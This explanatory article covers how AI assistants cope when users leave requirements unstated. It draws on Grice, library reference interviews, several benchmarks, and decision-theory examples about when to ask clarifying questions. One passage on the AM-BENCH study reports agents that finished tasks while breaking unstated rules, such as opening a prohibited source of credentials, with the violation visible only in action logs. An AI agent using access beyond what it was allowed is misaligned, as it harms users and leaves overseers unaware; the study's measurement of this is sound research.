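# How AI assistants make recommendations when users leave requirements unstated

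## What does a request for a recommendation leave out, and why?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer requests in ordinary language, usually using a large language model. Many people now use them to help choose a laptop, a restaurant or an insurance policy. Their requests seldom include everything a good answer depends on, so a suggestion can meet every stated requirement and still be useless to the user. Reference librarians were already describing this problem in the 1960s, and philosophers and linguists have explained much of why speakers leave things out.

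In the request "Find me a hotel near the conference for three nights," the stated need, meaning what the user explicitly asks for, is a location and a length of stay. Dozens of hotels might meet it. A hotel with rooms only in the wrong week also meets it, and so does one whose only entrance is up a flight of stairs, even if the guest uses a wheelchair.

A hidden constraint is a condition that the request does not mention but that a recommendation must meet to be of any use. For example, a guest in a wheelchair cannot use a hotel that is only accessible by stairs. A preference makes one acceptable option better than another without ruling the other out. A guest who likes a large breakfast can still stay at a hotel that serves a small one, but will like it slightly less.

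### Four kinds of missing requirement

What the hotel request leaves out falls into four kinds, according to where an assistant could find the missing fact.

| Kind | In the hotel request | Where the fact is | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense constraint | Reception must be open when the guest arrives | General knowledge of how hotels work | Reasoning |
| Recorded constraint | The dates of the stay | The user's calendar | Looking it up |
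| Private constraint | Step-free access | The user's head | Asking |
| Unformed preference | A room facing away from the street | Nowhere yet | Helping the user learn |

A common-sense constraint follows from how the world works, so anyone can recognise it without knowing about the particular user. For example, a guest who cannot collect a key cannot use the room. The car wash question, a well-known test, depends on a constraint of this kind, because the car itself has to make the trip. A recorded constraint is a fact about the user in data the assistant can read, such as a calendar, a profile or a device setting. A private constraint is one that only the user knows and would state at once if asked. An unformed preference is one the user does not yet have, because they do not know that the feature exists or what it does. The guest in the example has never thought about which way a hotel room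 faces, and will start to care when delivery lorries arrive at two in the morning.

Sorting these omissions matters because a remedy that works for one kind does little for another. An assistant can't infer that a particular guest uses a wheelchair by reasoning about hotels. Asking for the dates wastes the user's time if they are already in the calendar, and asking whether reception should be open when the user arrives sounds absurd. Asking also works badly for preferences the user may not have formed, such as whether the room should face away from the street. The user may well answer, but psychologists who study constructed preferences have found that people often make up such answers on the spot.

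Which category a requirement falls into depends on what the assistant can read. If it doesn't have permission to open the user's calendar, it has to ask for the dates, so they are a private constraint for that assistant. If the user's travel profile lists step-free access, that requirement is a recorded one. Some requirements take both common sense and a search of the user's information. The assistant can infer that reception must be open when the user arrives, but the arrival time may be in a flight confirmation in the user's email. If the assistant never opens that email, it can send someone who lands at 23:40 to a hotel whose desk closes at 22:00.

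### Underspecification and ambiguity

A request is underspecified when it fits several sets of requirements that call for different answers. The hotel request could come from a guest who needs step-free access or from one who does not, and the best hotel for one may be useless or needlessly expensive for the other.

An ambiguous phrase, by contrast, has two meanings. "A hotel by the bank" is ambiguous because the bank could be a riverside or a place that keeps money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity illustrates the difference with "is an uncle". The phrase covers a mother's brother and a father's brother, but it has a single meaning that leaves open which parent is involved. Similarly, "a hotel near the conference" leaves open whether there are stairs at the door. A listener can understand the phrase perfectly and still lack the information needed to answer the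 request well.

Linguists often define underspecification more broadly. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, a thesis on questions people ask language models, calls a query underspecified when its wording permits several interpretations and choosing one requires outside knowledge that the model typically lacks. Under this definition, ambiguity is one source of underspecification, alongside vagueness (how near is "near"?) and missing parts (as in "Paracetamol is better", which doesn't say what it is better than). For recommendations, it is useful to keep ambiguity separate because an attentive reader can notice an ambiguous word and ask which sense the user meant, whereas the hotel request contains no word about stairs that could prompt a question.

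### What the gaps do to the odds

A few unstated requirements can rule out most of the options that meet the stated need. If 40 hotels meet the stated need but only 6 meet every requirement, including the unstated ones, an assistant that picks at random among the 40 will succeed 15% of the time.

More generally, if there are *k* independent hidden constraints and a share *p* of the options meets each one, the chance that a random pick meets them all is the product of the shares:

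P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

When half the options meet each constraint, the chance of success is 1 in 2^k. That is 50% with one hidden constraint, 12.5% with three, and about 3% with five. The 15% in the hotel example corresponds to a little under three such constraints. An assistant that learns one constraint and filters by it doubles its chance of success, however many remain.

Multiplying the odds assumes that features are independent, but in real options they often aren't. Suppose 20 of the 40 hotels have a reception that stays open all night and 20 have step-free access. If the two features are independent, 10 hotels have both. If large modern hotels tend to have both features, the number could be as high as 20, and if the step-free hotels are the small ones with no night desk, it could be zero. The product is therefore a guide to how quickly the odds fall, and the true figure for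 any one city could be much higher or lower.

Assistants also don't pick at random. One that favours large, well-reviewed hotels will meet many requirements by luck, since such hotels suit most guests. It is less likely to meet requirements that few guests share, and reviewers rarely mention those. The calculation also leaves out preferences, which determine which of the 6 acceptable hotels is best.

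### Why speakers leave things out

People leave out so many requirements partly because of how conversation works between people. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity in which each participant expects the others to contribute what the shared purpose calls for at that moment. Two of the maxims Grice draws from this principle concern quantity. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

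Grice was less sure about the maxim against saying too much, because one could argue that unnecessary detail merely wastes time. It can also mislead, since a listener may assume that the speaker had some reason for mentioning it. If a user asked a travel agent for "a hotel near the conference for three nights, with a reception that is open when I arrive", the agent would wonder what was unusual about the arrival. Users therefore have good reason not to spell out common-sense constraints.

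The same expectations apply to the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry repeats Grice's example of one person saying they are low on gas and another replying that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be uncooperative if the person giving it believed the station was closed, so the driver assumes it is open. People make similar assumptions with software. A user who gets the name of a hotel assumes that it will have a room on the right nights and somebody at the desk, although neither the user nor the assistant mentioned these things.

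This account explains private constraints less well. Under the maxim about saying enough, the user should mention needing step-free access, since no listener could work it out. A user who leaves it out has misjudged something, perhaps how much the listener already knows. A colleague who has travelled with the user for years would not need to be told, and neither would the travel agent who booked the user's last five trips. Huang's thesis describes this in terms of common ground, the facts, surroundings and earlier conversation that two people know they share. Language models have little of it, at best the date, perhaps a location, and whatever earlier chats the system stores. When Huang typed "When did we become a unified country?" into Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, it answered about the United States, whereas someone talking to Huang in person would have known who "we" were.

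Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, gave a mathematical argument that leaving things to the listener is efficient. They measured a listener's uncertainty with Shannon entropy, the average number of bits of information it takes to settle which of the possible meanings *M* the speaker intends:

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

A listener who also knows the context *C* has a smaller uncertainty, H[M|C]. Whenever the context carries any information about the meaning,

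H[M] > H[M|C]

An efficient speaker gives only the information that the context does not. Anyone who receives the message without that context starts out more uncertain about what it means, and the message contains too little information to resolve that uncertainty, so it looks incomplete.

Suppose the three nights in the hotel request could begin on any of eight dates, all equally likely to somebody who knows nothing about the trip. That person's uncertainty about the date is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A colleague going to the same conference already knows the date and has zero uncertainty, so stating it would be wasted effort. An assistant that can't see the calendar still has 3 bits of uncertainty after reading the same request.

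The argument assumes that speaker and listener have very similar models of language and of the world, and the same ability to use context. This assumption holds well between colleagues but badly between a user and an assistant. Piantadosi and colleagues also say that not every omission is efficient, and give the case of a language that leaves out information the context does not supply. A request that doesn't mention the user's need for step-free access leaves out information of this kind.

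"The Communicative Function of Ambiguity in Language" found that in English, German and Dutch, short and frequent word forms tend to have more meanings than long and rare ones. This is what one would expect if languages reuse their easiest forms and listeners work out the intended meaning from context. These data are about words, so they are only weak evidence about what someone leaves out when asking for a hotel. The paper's mathematical argument could still apply to such requests, because it makes no assumption about what the meanings or contexts are.

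In an experiment they cite, by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005), participants took care to say "small bat" when a larger bat was also present, but were much less careful to say "baseball bat" when the other object was the flying animal. So speakers add detail when they notice two things of the same kind that a listener might confuse. A user typing a hotel request isn't looking at 40 hotels, half of them with stairs, which may be one reason the stairs don't come to mind.

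### The librarian's answer

Both of these accounts assume a speaker who knows what they want and decides how much of it to say. Librarians met many people who had not got that far. In 1968 Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described four levels through which a need passes before it reaches the reference desk:

- The visceral need is the actual need, which may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction that the person could not put into words.
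- The conscious need is a description in the person's own mind, rambling and ill-defined.
- The formalized need is a clear statement of the question in concrete terms.
- The compromised need is the question as the person finally presents it, recast to suit what they think the system can deliver.

A traveller might start with a faint dread about a trip, then realise that they are worried about getting around a strange city in a wheelchair and being rested for a talk on the second morning. They might then work out that they need a quiet hotel with step-free access, no more than ten minutes from the venue. But they ask the assistant for "a hotel near the conference for three nights". Booking sites have taught people to give the details that fit a search form, such as a place and a number of nights. An assistant that reads free text could use all of the traveller's requirements, but a user with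 years of practice on search forms may never state them.

Taylor's remedy was the reference interview, in which the librarian works backwards from the compromised question towards the need behind it. From taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists, Taylor identified five things they try to find out: the subject, the purpose behind the question, the background of the person asking, how the question relates to the way the library organises its files, and what sort of answer the person will accept.

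Taylor judged that purpose was probably the most critical of the five. People who cannot define what they want can usually explain why they need it, and the explanation often changes the search. According to Taylor, every reference librarian knows that "inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want." One request for an address in a directory turned into a search on molds, and a person who wanted to check whether a certain place existed actually needed information on rat repellents.

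For assistants too, asking about purpose can reveal a constraint that nobody has guessed. An assistant can ask whether the user needs step-free access only if it has already thought of step-free access, which is one of many things it might ask about. If it asks what the trip is for and what would make it go badly, the user has a chance to mention a wheelchair.

The librarians also used techniques other than questions. They would pause to run a quick search, then bring back some results and ask whether they were on the right track. They relied on what they knew about regular visitors, an older form of looking up a constraint. One librarian saw little value in asking people to write their question down, because writing gives no feedback and dialogue matters most.

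Taylor's evidence is limited. Taylor acknowledged that no quantitative data on the process existed, and the account of what inquirers want comes from the librarians who served them. Taylor chose specialist libraries because their users were highly motivated and had an idea of what would count as an answer. Tourists and shoppers may be easier to satisfy, or even vaguer about what they want. The four levels are best read as a description by experienced practitioners, which later researchers could test.

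### What real requests contain

Some counts now exist, though the best of them come from factual questions. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sorted underspecified questions into four types. Each has a counterpart in the hotel request:

- A necessary component is missing. "What's the capital?" does not name a country, and the hotel request does not give the dates.
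- A word or a reference is undetermined. "The Giants" could be a football team or a baseball team, and "the conference" could be either of two that meet in the same city that week.
- The perspective or level of detail is undetermined. A war can break out in the political or the military sense, and a hotel can be near in metres or in minutes.
- The standard or preference is undetermined. "The best smartwatches" depends on what the buyer values, and how near is near enough depends on the guest.

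The three researchers then had a language model, Qwen3-4B, label 3,824 questions from four datasets that developers use to test how well models answer questions. It marked as underspecified 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions.

These percentages are rough. The labelling model's answers matched existing human labels on 71% of one set of 855 questions, and on 77% of a smaller set that an expert had checked, so it gets about a quarter of questions wrong. A model that wrongly flagged one clear question in five would produce a rate of 20% for a dataset with no underspecified questions. Some of its reasons are also doubtful. It flagged a question about which disease killed a Hungarian composer's father because historians disagree about the cause of death, but that disagreement doesn't make the question unclear.

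Some evidence suggests that the labels identify a real difficulty. Huang and colleagues had language models rewrite the flagged questions to remove the gaps. OpenAI's GPT-4o's score for matching the reference answers then rose from 37.0% to 57.3% on the flagged questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. But the model that did the rewriting could see the correct answer, so the gain is an upper limit on what clearer wording could achieve.

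A more important limitation for recommendations is that each of the taxonomy's types attaches to some expression in the question, such as a name that could refer to two things or an adjective without a standard. The taxonomy suits requests like "Find the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo", an example from Huang's thesis. The human label notes that the request doesn't give the travel dates or say whether the user wants a return ticket, and anyone who knows what a flight booking involves can spot those gaps from the wording. Nothing in the wording of the hotel request points to step-free access, so a classifier could check every word, find the conference and the dates, and label the request complete.

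Such requirements tend to surface after somebody has made a suggestion. In *Investigating Characteristics of Media Recommendation Solicitation in r/ifyoulikeblank*, Bhuiyan, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied a Reddit forum where people name a few songs, films or games they like and ask strangers for more. They collected 19,715 posts from January to September 2022, then read and coded 1,511 exchanges, each made up of a post, a comment and the original poster's reply.

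Many posters came to the forum after searching Google or Spotify without success, and some did not know the name of what they wanted. One liked the artwork of a role-playing game and asked for search terms to find more of it, which is close to Taylor's conscious need. People also volunteered context that a search box has no place for, such as the activity they had in mind, how many friends would be playing, how they were feeling, or whether they had time for a hundred-hour game. None of the four commercial services that the researchers checked (IMDB, Spotify, Steam and Amazon Books) offered a filter for how much time a user has.

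Even these fuller requests left things out. Posters edited their posts to add criteria, or named a new criterion only when a suggestion had missed it. One poster liked a singer whom a commenter had suggested, but then wrote that it was "such a shame that I can't find her on Spotify". Availability on Spotify had been a requirement all along, or close to one, but the poster mentioned it only after a recommendation failed to meet it. Bhuiyan and colleagues also found 44 conversations with at least three rounds of back-and-forth. In 12 of them, the poster and a commenter refined the suggestions as new restrictions came up.

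The study can't be used to estimate how often requests in general lack something important, because its coded sample contains only exchanges in which the poster wrote back, and people who turn to strangers after hours of fruitless searching probably have harder requests than most. The stakes were also low. An unsuitable song wastes a few minutes of the listener's time, whereas the traveller finds out about the stairs when arriving with a suitcase the night before the conference.

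## What does it cost to leave requirements unstated?

Researchers measure the effect of omitting a requirement by giving a model the same task twice, once with the requirement stated and once without it, and grading both answers against the complete list of requirements. They have done this with developers' prompts, computer tasks and personal advice, and less strictly with film and book requests. The measured loss ranges from almost nothing to the entire value of the answer, depending largely on whether the model could have guessed the missing requirement.

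### Requirements that models can often guess

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined the standing instructions that developers write for applications that use language models. One of its three tasks was a trip adviser, whose developer might specify a friendly tone but forget to mention visas. For each task, the researchers compiled 20 plausible requirements that at least one of three annotators considered important. Each prompt stated ten of them, and the selection rotated so that each requirement appeared in half the prompts. Within each task, the test inputs and the number of stated requirements stayed constant.

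Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. However, in 41.1% of cases the model still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Models met 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, when they were unstated, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in some situations, such as warning about bad weather. Many of the unstated constraints on a recommendation are also conditional, since only some trips require a visa and only some guests need step-free access.

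Models also met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. The rate at which a model met the same unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When Yang and colleagues moved prompts to a newer version of the same model family, this rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text because the old version already produced it would have had no warning of the change.

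These models are now old, and the strongest of the three in the main comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini, guessed the most unstated requirements, so current models may well do better. Yang and colleagues also consider the problem less serious for individual users than for developers, because a one-off request needs only one satisfactory reply. That is reasonable when the user can judge the reply on sight, but a traveller can't tell from a hotel's name whether there are stairs at the door.

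### Requirements that models cannot guess

The losses are far larger when the missing requirement is a rule the model is unlikely to infer. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a report from access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version states everything. The other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model context and run its tools.

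The intended task, model, harness and grading stayed the same across all seven versions of the instructions, and there were 20,160 runs in total. An agent succeeded only if it completed the task and met every constraint, including any missing from its instructions.

| Instructions | Completed the task | Complied with constraints | Succeeded at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
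| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, most agents did not finish, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished about as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. For example, an agent could set the directory permissions correctly and still fail because it had opened a prohibited source of credentials.

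The score of zero is largely due to how the researchers built the tasks. They included tools that reach protected information, removed the request's restrictions on access, and did not reply to agents that asked. These agents were like an assistant whose user has not mentioned a wheelchair. The result therefore shows how badly agents can fail when a private constraint is omitted, but it is weak evidence about how well they reason. The task design also explains why the figures look so much worse than Yang's, since many of Yang's requirements were habits of good writing that models had already learned in training.

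Agents rarely asked about missing constraints. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. They gave each run that contained a question the average score of the same model and harness on the complete instructions. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask, while one with a clear goal and working tools can finish the run without asking.

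GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the six underspecified versions. Part of that drop could reflect sensible caution, because a run that ends in an unanswered question counts as incomplete.

Shopping assistants also score lower on CoShop when they have only some of the user's preferences, and on EComAgentBench as implicit requirements accumulate.

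### Hints and mistakes

Users sometimes give a requirement indirectly or get it wrong. *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RecBench+, a collection of about 30,000 film and book requests built to test both cases. An explicit request might ask for films featuring Gwyneth Paltrow. An implicit one asks for films with the same cinematographer as *Stay Hungry* and *Beethoven*, so the model must first identify the cinematographer. A misinformed request contains an error, such as crediting *Avatar* to Steven Spielberg. The researchers drew the conditions for all three kinds from the same film and book data, but the sets of requests differ in size, so the comparison is looser than one that pairs every request with its own variants.

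For films, 71.4% of GPT-4o's recommendations met the conditions in explicit requests, 30.1% in implicit ones and 10.6% in misinformed ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, dropped less between explicit and implicit requests, from 65.1% to 49.6%. Books did not show the same steady decline. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on explicit requests, 47.2% on implicit ones and 50.0% on misinformed ones, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did best on the misinformed requests.

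Implicit requests in RecBench+ still contain a clue from which a model with enough knowledge of cinema can infer the condition. The film results therefore show how much recommendations worsen when a model has to infer it, and probably understate how much they would worsen if the user omitted the condition altogether. For misinformed film requests, the models usually still returned a list of films, most of which did not meet the condition. GPT-4o gave no recommendation for 27.0% of these requests, and none of the other six models did so for more than 11%.

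### Supplying the requirement later

A user who has left something out can add it in the next message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models cope with this. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. A language model playing the user opened with the overall aim, then revealed at most one piece per message. In one arithmetic problem, it first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. It mentions only later that Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. By the end, the model being tested has all the information in the original instruction.

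Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. The rewording explains little of the drop. When Laban and colleagues put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score on average.

The researchers ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They define ability, or aptitude, as the score *S* that a model reaches in its best runs on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its best and worst runs:

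A = P₉₀(S)

U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in only six runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still reach a good answer, but much less dependably, and a user who has the conversation once gets only one run.

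Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models' tendency to propose a full solution before they have the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on that solution when new facts arrive. When the simulated user restated every requirement in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when given the complete instruction at the start. The researchers advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

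Newer models still lose points in this test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison and found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. They then replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had each model answer the final message again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, which suggests that early wrong answers aren't the main cause of the loss. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations succeeded after the change, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed, so earlier replies evidently help in some conversations and hurt in others.

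*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. It argues that the models have the ability they need, but the conversation breaks down because of a gap between what the user means and what the model understands. This fits the small loss of aptitude, and it would also allow for a loss even with the early answers erased.

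None of the six tasks is a recommendation, but a further trial suggests which kinds of request are at risk. Two models translated a document equally well whether they received it in instalments or all at once, because they could translate each new batch of sentences without revising the others. A hotel recommendation can't be divided this way, since learning that a guest uses a wheelchair can change the whole answer. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, both models that Laban and colleagues tested became much less reliable when the information was split across just two messages, so a single delay may be enough to cause trouble.

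### When the missing fact concerns the user's safety

Some omissions can put the user in danger. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun et al., 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a test made up of 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of the person asking, which covers facts such as age, occupation, mental health and any history of self-harm. In one, a person asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love, and the profile adds that they are 23 and anxious. Six models answered the same questions with and without the profiles.

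The profiles raised the average safety rating from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Wu and colleagues illustrate the danger with two people who ask the same question and get the same sympathetic reply. The reply comforts one person but precedes a fatal act by the other, who was already suicidal. The suicidal person's state of mind was a private constraint, and a reply that ignored it could be dangerous even if it sounded kind.

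Part of the improvement comes from how the answers were scored. The rating combines sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances, and a model can hardly fit its answer to circumstances it hasn't been given. The ratings also describe the text of the answers, so they don't measure how many people would have been harmed. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 with rubrics written by physicians, has a theme that rewards models for seeking missing context. That theme doesn't measure how much worse the advice becomes without the context.

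Wu and colleagues also built a system that asks for the most useful facts before answering. It improved safety ratings by up to 31.6% and asked an average of 2.7 questions. Those questions lengthen the conversation, and some evidence suggests that medical answers get worse as conversations go on. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test that uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first answer to 59.0 on the third. Later questions may be harder than opening ones, so length may not explain the whole drop.

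### The cost of stating everything

Users could avoid many of these losses by writing out every requirement they know of, but this takes time. When Yang and colleagues stated 19 requirements in a prompt, it ran to roughly 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. Someone typing 40 words a minute would need more than five minutes to write that much, plus time to think of the requirements. That may be worthwhile when looking for a hotel for a wheelchair user, but it is far too long when looking for a song. Users also can't write out preferences they haven't formed.

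Models also meet requirements less reliably when the prompt lists many of them. In Yang's tests, they met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the requirements conflicted, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. For example, Llama's rate of mentioning transport options fell by 63.9 percentage points.

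These losses matter more for a recommendation that has to meet every constraint, because the chances multiply, as they did for the 40 hotels. For 19 independent constraints, the two rates give:

0.987¹⁹ ≈ 0.78

0.850¹⁹ ≈ 0.05

About four in five answers meet every requirement on the list at the higher rate, compared with about one in twenty at the lower rate. But many of Yang's requirements concern style, and missing one of those does little harm.

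Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the number of explicit conditions in film requests. With more conditions, the models' recommendations matched the reference lists more closely, because fewer films remained to choose from. But a smaller share of the recommendations met all the conditions.

Stating only some well-chosen requirements can work as well as stating them all. Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to decide which requirements to state to Llama-3.3-70B. For the trip adviser, the search cut the average prompt from 299 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed about the same (80.3% before and 81.0% after). Across the three tasks, it removed just over half the requirements, especially those about format, which models tend to meet without being told.

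Ordinary users have no such search procedure and can't easily tell which requirements a model will meet without being told. Even developers seem to choose poorly which requirements to state. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts without being told, so many of them were probably unnecessary to write down.

### Three costs to the user

Most of these tests count wrong answers, but some wrong answers harm the user much more than others. If the user acts on a wrong recommendation, the harm depends largely on when they notice the mistake. A traveller who spots the stairs in a photograph before booking has lost a minute, while one who discovers them on arrival may have paid for a non-refundable room.

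A user who catches the problem early needs extra turns to correct it. The posters in Bhuiyan's Reddit study did this whenever they had to explain why a suggestion was unsuitable. With an assistant, each correction takes time to write, and the multi-turn results suggest that the corrected answer may still be worse than one based on a complete request. Starting a new conversation may give a better answer, but the user then has to gather everything they have said so far.

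The user may also make a poor choice and never notice. Suppose the traveller belongs to a loyalty scheme that would have made an equally good hotel €40 a night cheaper, but doesn't think to mention it to the assistant. The traveller pays €120 too much over three nights, enjoys the stay and remains satisfied with the assistant's recommendation.

This loss doesn't show up in complaints or follow-up messages, and the traveller might well rate the assistant as excellent. The AM-Bench runs with missing constraints could mislead a user in the same way, because the agent may deliver a correct file while the evidence that it broke a rule is in a log of its actions. A company that relied on user feedback could count both cases as successes. To find the failures, somebody has to know all the requirements and check the result against them.

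## When should an assistant guess, ask or hedge?

An assistant that suspects that a user has left out a requirement can guess it, ask about it, or hedge with an answer that works either way. The best choice depends on how likely the requirement is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much trouble a question would cause. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a single scale for comparing these factors.

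### The value of a question

Given an underspecified request, the assistant assigns each possible set of requirements *s* a probability P(s), and each recommendation *a* a value V(a, s), which is how good *a* would be for a user with those requirements. If it answers at once, it should pick the recommendation with the highest expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities:

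Value of guessing = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) V(a, s)

If it asks first, it can choose after hearing the reply. Each reply *r* changes the probabilities to P(s | r), and the assistant picks whatever is best under the new ones. Before it asks, it can average over the replies it might get:

Value with the reply = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) V(a, s)

The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the assistant learns a missing fact before choosing. Howard set out this way of valuing information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Asking a question also burdens the user, mainly by taking time and patience. The assistant should ask when the value of the information outweighs that burden.

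A question can't improve a recommendation if every possible answer would lead to the same one. For example, an assistant that would suggest the same hotel to business travellers and tourists has no reason to ask which the user is.

### A cake for the office

A user asks for a cake for an office party, and the assistant is choosing between two. The walnut cake is worth 10 if no guest has a nut allergy and −100 if one does. The nut-free cake is worth 8 in both cases. A question costs 1, and the user will answer it correctly. If *p* is the chance that at least one guest is allergic, the three courses of action have these expected values:

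Walnut: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

Nut-free: 8

Ask, then choose: 10(1 − p) + 8p − 1 = 9 − 2p

| Chance of an allergy | Walnut | Nut-free | Ask first | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 8 | 9.00 | Walnut |
| 1% | 8.90 | 8 | 8.98 | Ask |
| 10% | −1.00 | 8 | 8.80 | Ask |
| 60% | −56.00 | 8 | 7.80 | Nut-free |

Asking is better than choosing the walnut cake when 9 − 2p is greater than 10 − 110p, so *p* must exceed 1/108, or about 0.9%. Asking is better than choosing the nut-free cake when 9 − 2p is greater than 8, so *p* must be below 50%. The assistant should therefore ask when *p* is between about 0.9% and 50%.

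Asking is not worthwhile at either end of the range, but for different reasons. When the chance of an allergy is below 0.9%, the danger that a question removes is too small to justify losing 1 point by asking. When it is above 50%, the nut-free cake is already a good answer. A question could only help by letting the guests have the walnut cake, which is 2 points better, and the chance of that is too small to justify losing the point.

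The severity of the harm affects only the lower end. If an allergic reaction counted as −1,000, asking would start to pay at about 0.1%, but it would still stop paying at 50%. The upper end depends on how much better the walnut cake is than the safe one. In general, asking wins when

c / (safe − harm) < p < 1 − c / (best − safe)

where *c* is the price of the question, *best* and *harm* are the two possible values of the risky option, and *safe* is the value of the safe one.

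At a 10% chance of an allergy, choosing the nut-free cake instead of the walnut cake raises the expected value from −1 to 8. Asking adds only another 0.8, after subtracting a penalty of 1 for the question. If the bakery sold nothing without nuts, the assistant would have to choose between the walnut cake and no cake, which is worth 0, and asking would add 8 after the same penalty. An assistant with a good safe option therefore needs to ask less often, even when the possible harm is severe.

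The number of guests matters too. If one person in a hundred has a nut allergy, the risk barely justifies asking about allergies when the cake is for one guest. With 20 unrelated guests, the chance that at least one is allergic is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The example also assumes that the user knows the answer, but people often don't know their colleagues' allergies. Suppose the chance of an allergy is 10%, but the user would know about it only 80% of the time. If the user replies that nobody is allergic, the remaining chance is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. The walnut cake is the better choice only if the chance is below about 1.8%, so the assistant should choose the nut-free cake whatever the user replies, which makes the question worthless.

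### Several questions and limited patience

Most requests have more than one gap, and the value of asking several questions isn't simply the sum of their separate values. Suppose the walnut cake also contains egg, and there is an independent 10% chance that a guest is allergic to egg. A plain cake without nuts or egg is worth 8 to everyone. Learning that nobody has a nut allergy doesn't make the walnut cake safe enough to order, because the egg risk remains. Asking only about nuts, or only about egg, is therefore worth nothing.

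There is an 81% chance that both allergies are absent, so an assistant that knew both facts would expect 9.62 instead of 8. If each question subtracts 0.5, and the assistant asks the second only if the first answer rules out an allergy, it can expect 8.67. An assistant that evaluated each question separately would ask neither. If each question subtracts 1, asking both in this way gives only 7.72, and the plain cake is better. A single question about any allergies would still be worth asking, because it gives 8.62 even after subtracting 1.

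Researchers studied this kind of problem, known as preference elicitation, well before language models. In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) proposed starting from a probability distribution over what the user might value, perhaps learned from similar people. At each step, their system asks the question with the highest value of information and updates the distribution. It stops when the expected loss from recommending something immediately falls below a set threshold. The system avoids a long questionnaire by skipping details of the user's tastes that could not affect the decision. However, choosing the best next question is a shortcut that can fail, as in the nuts and egg example.

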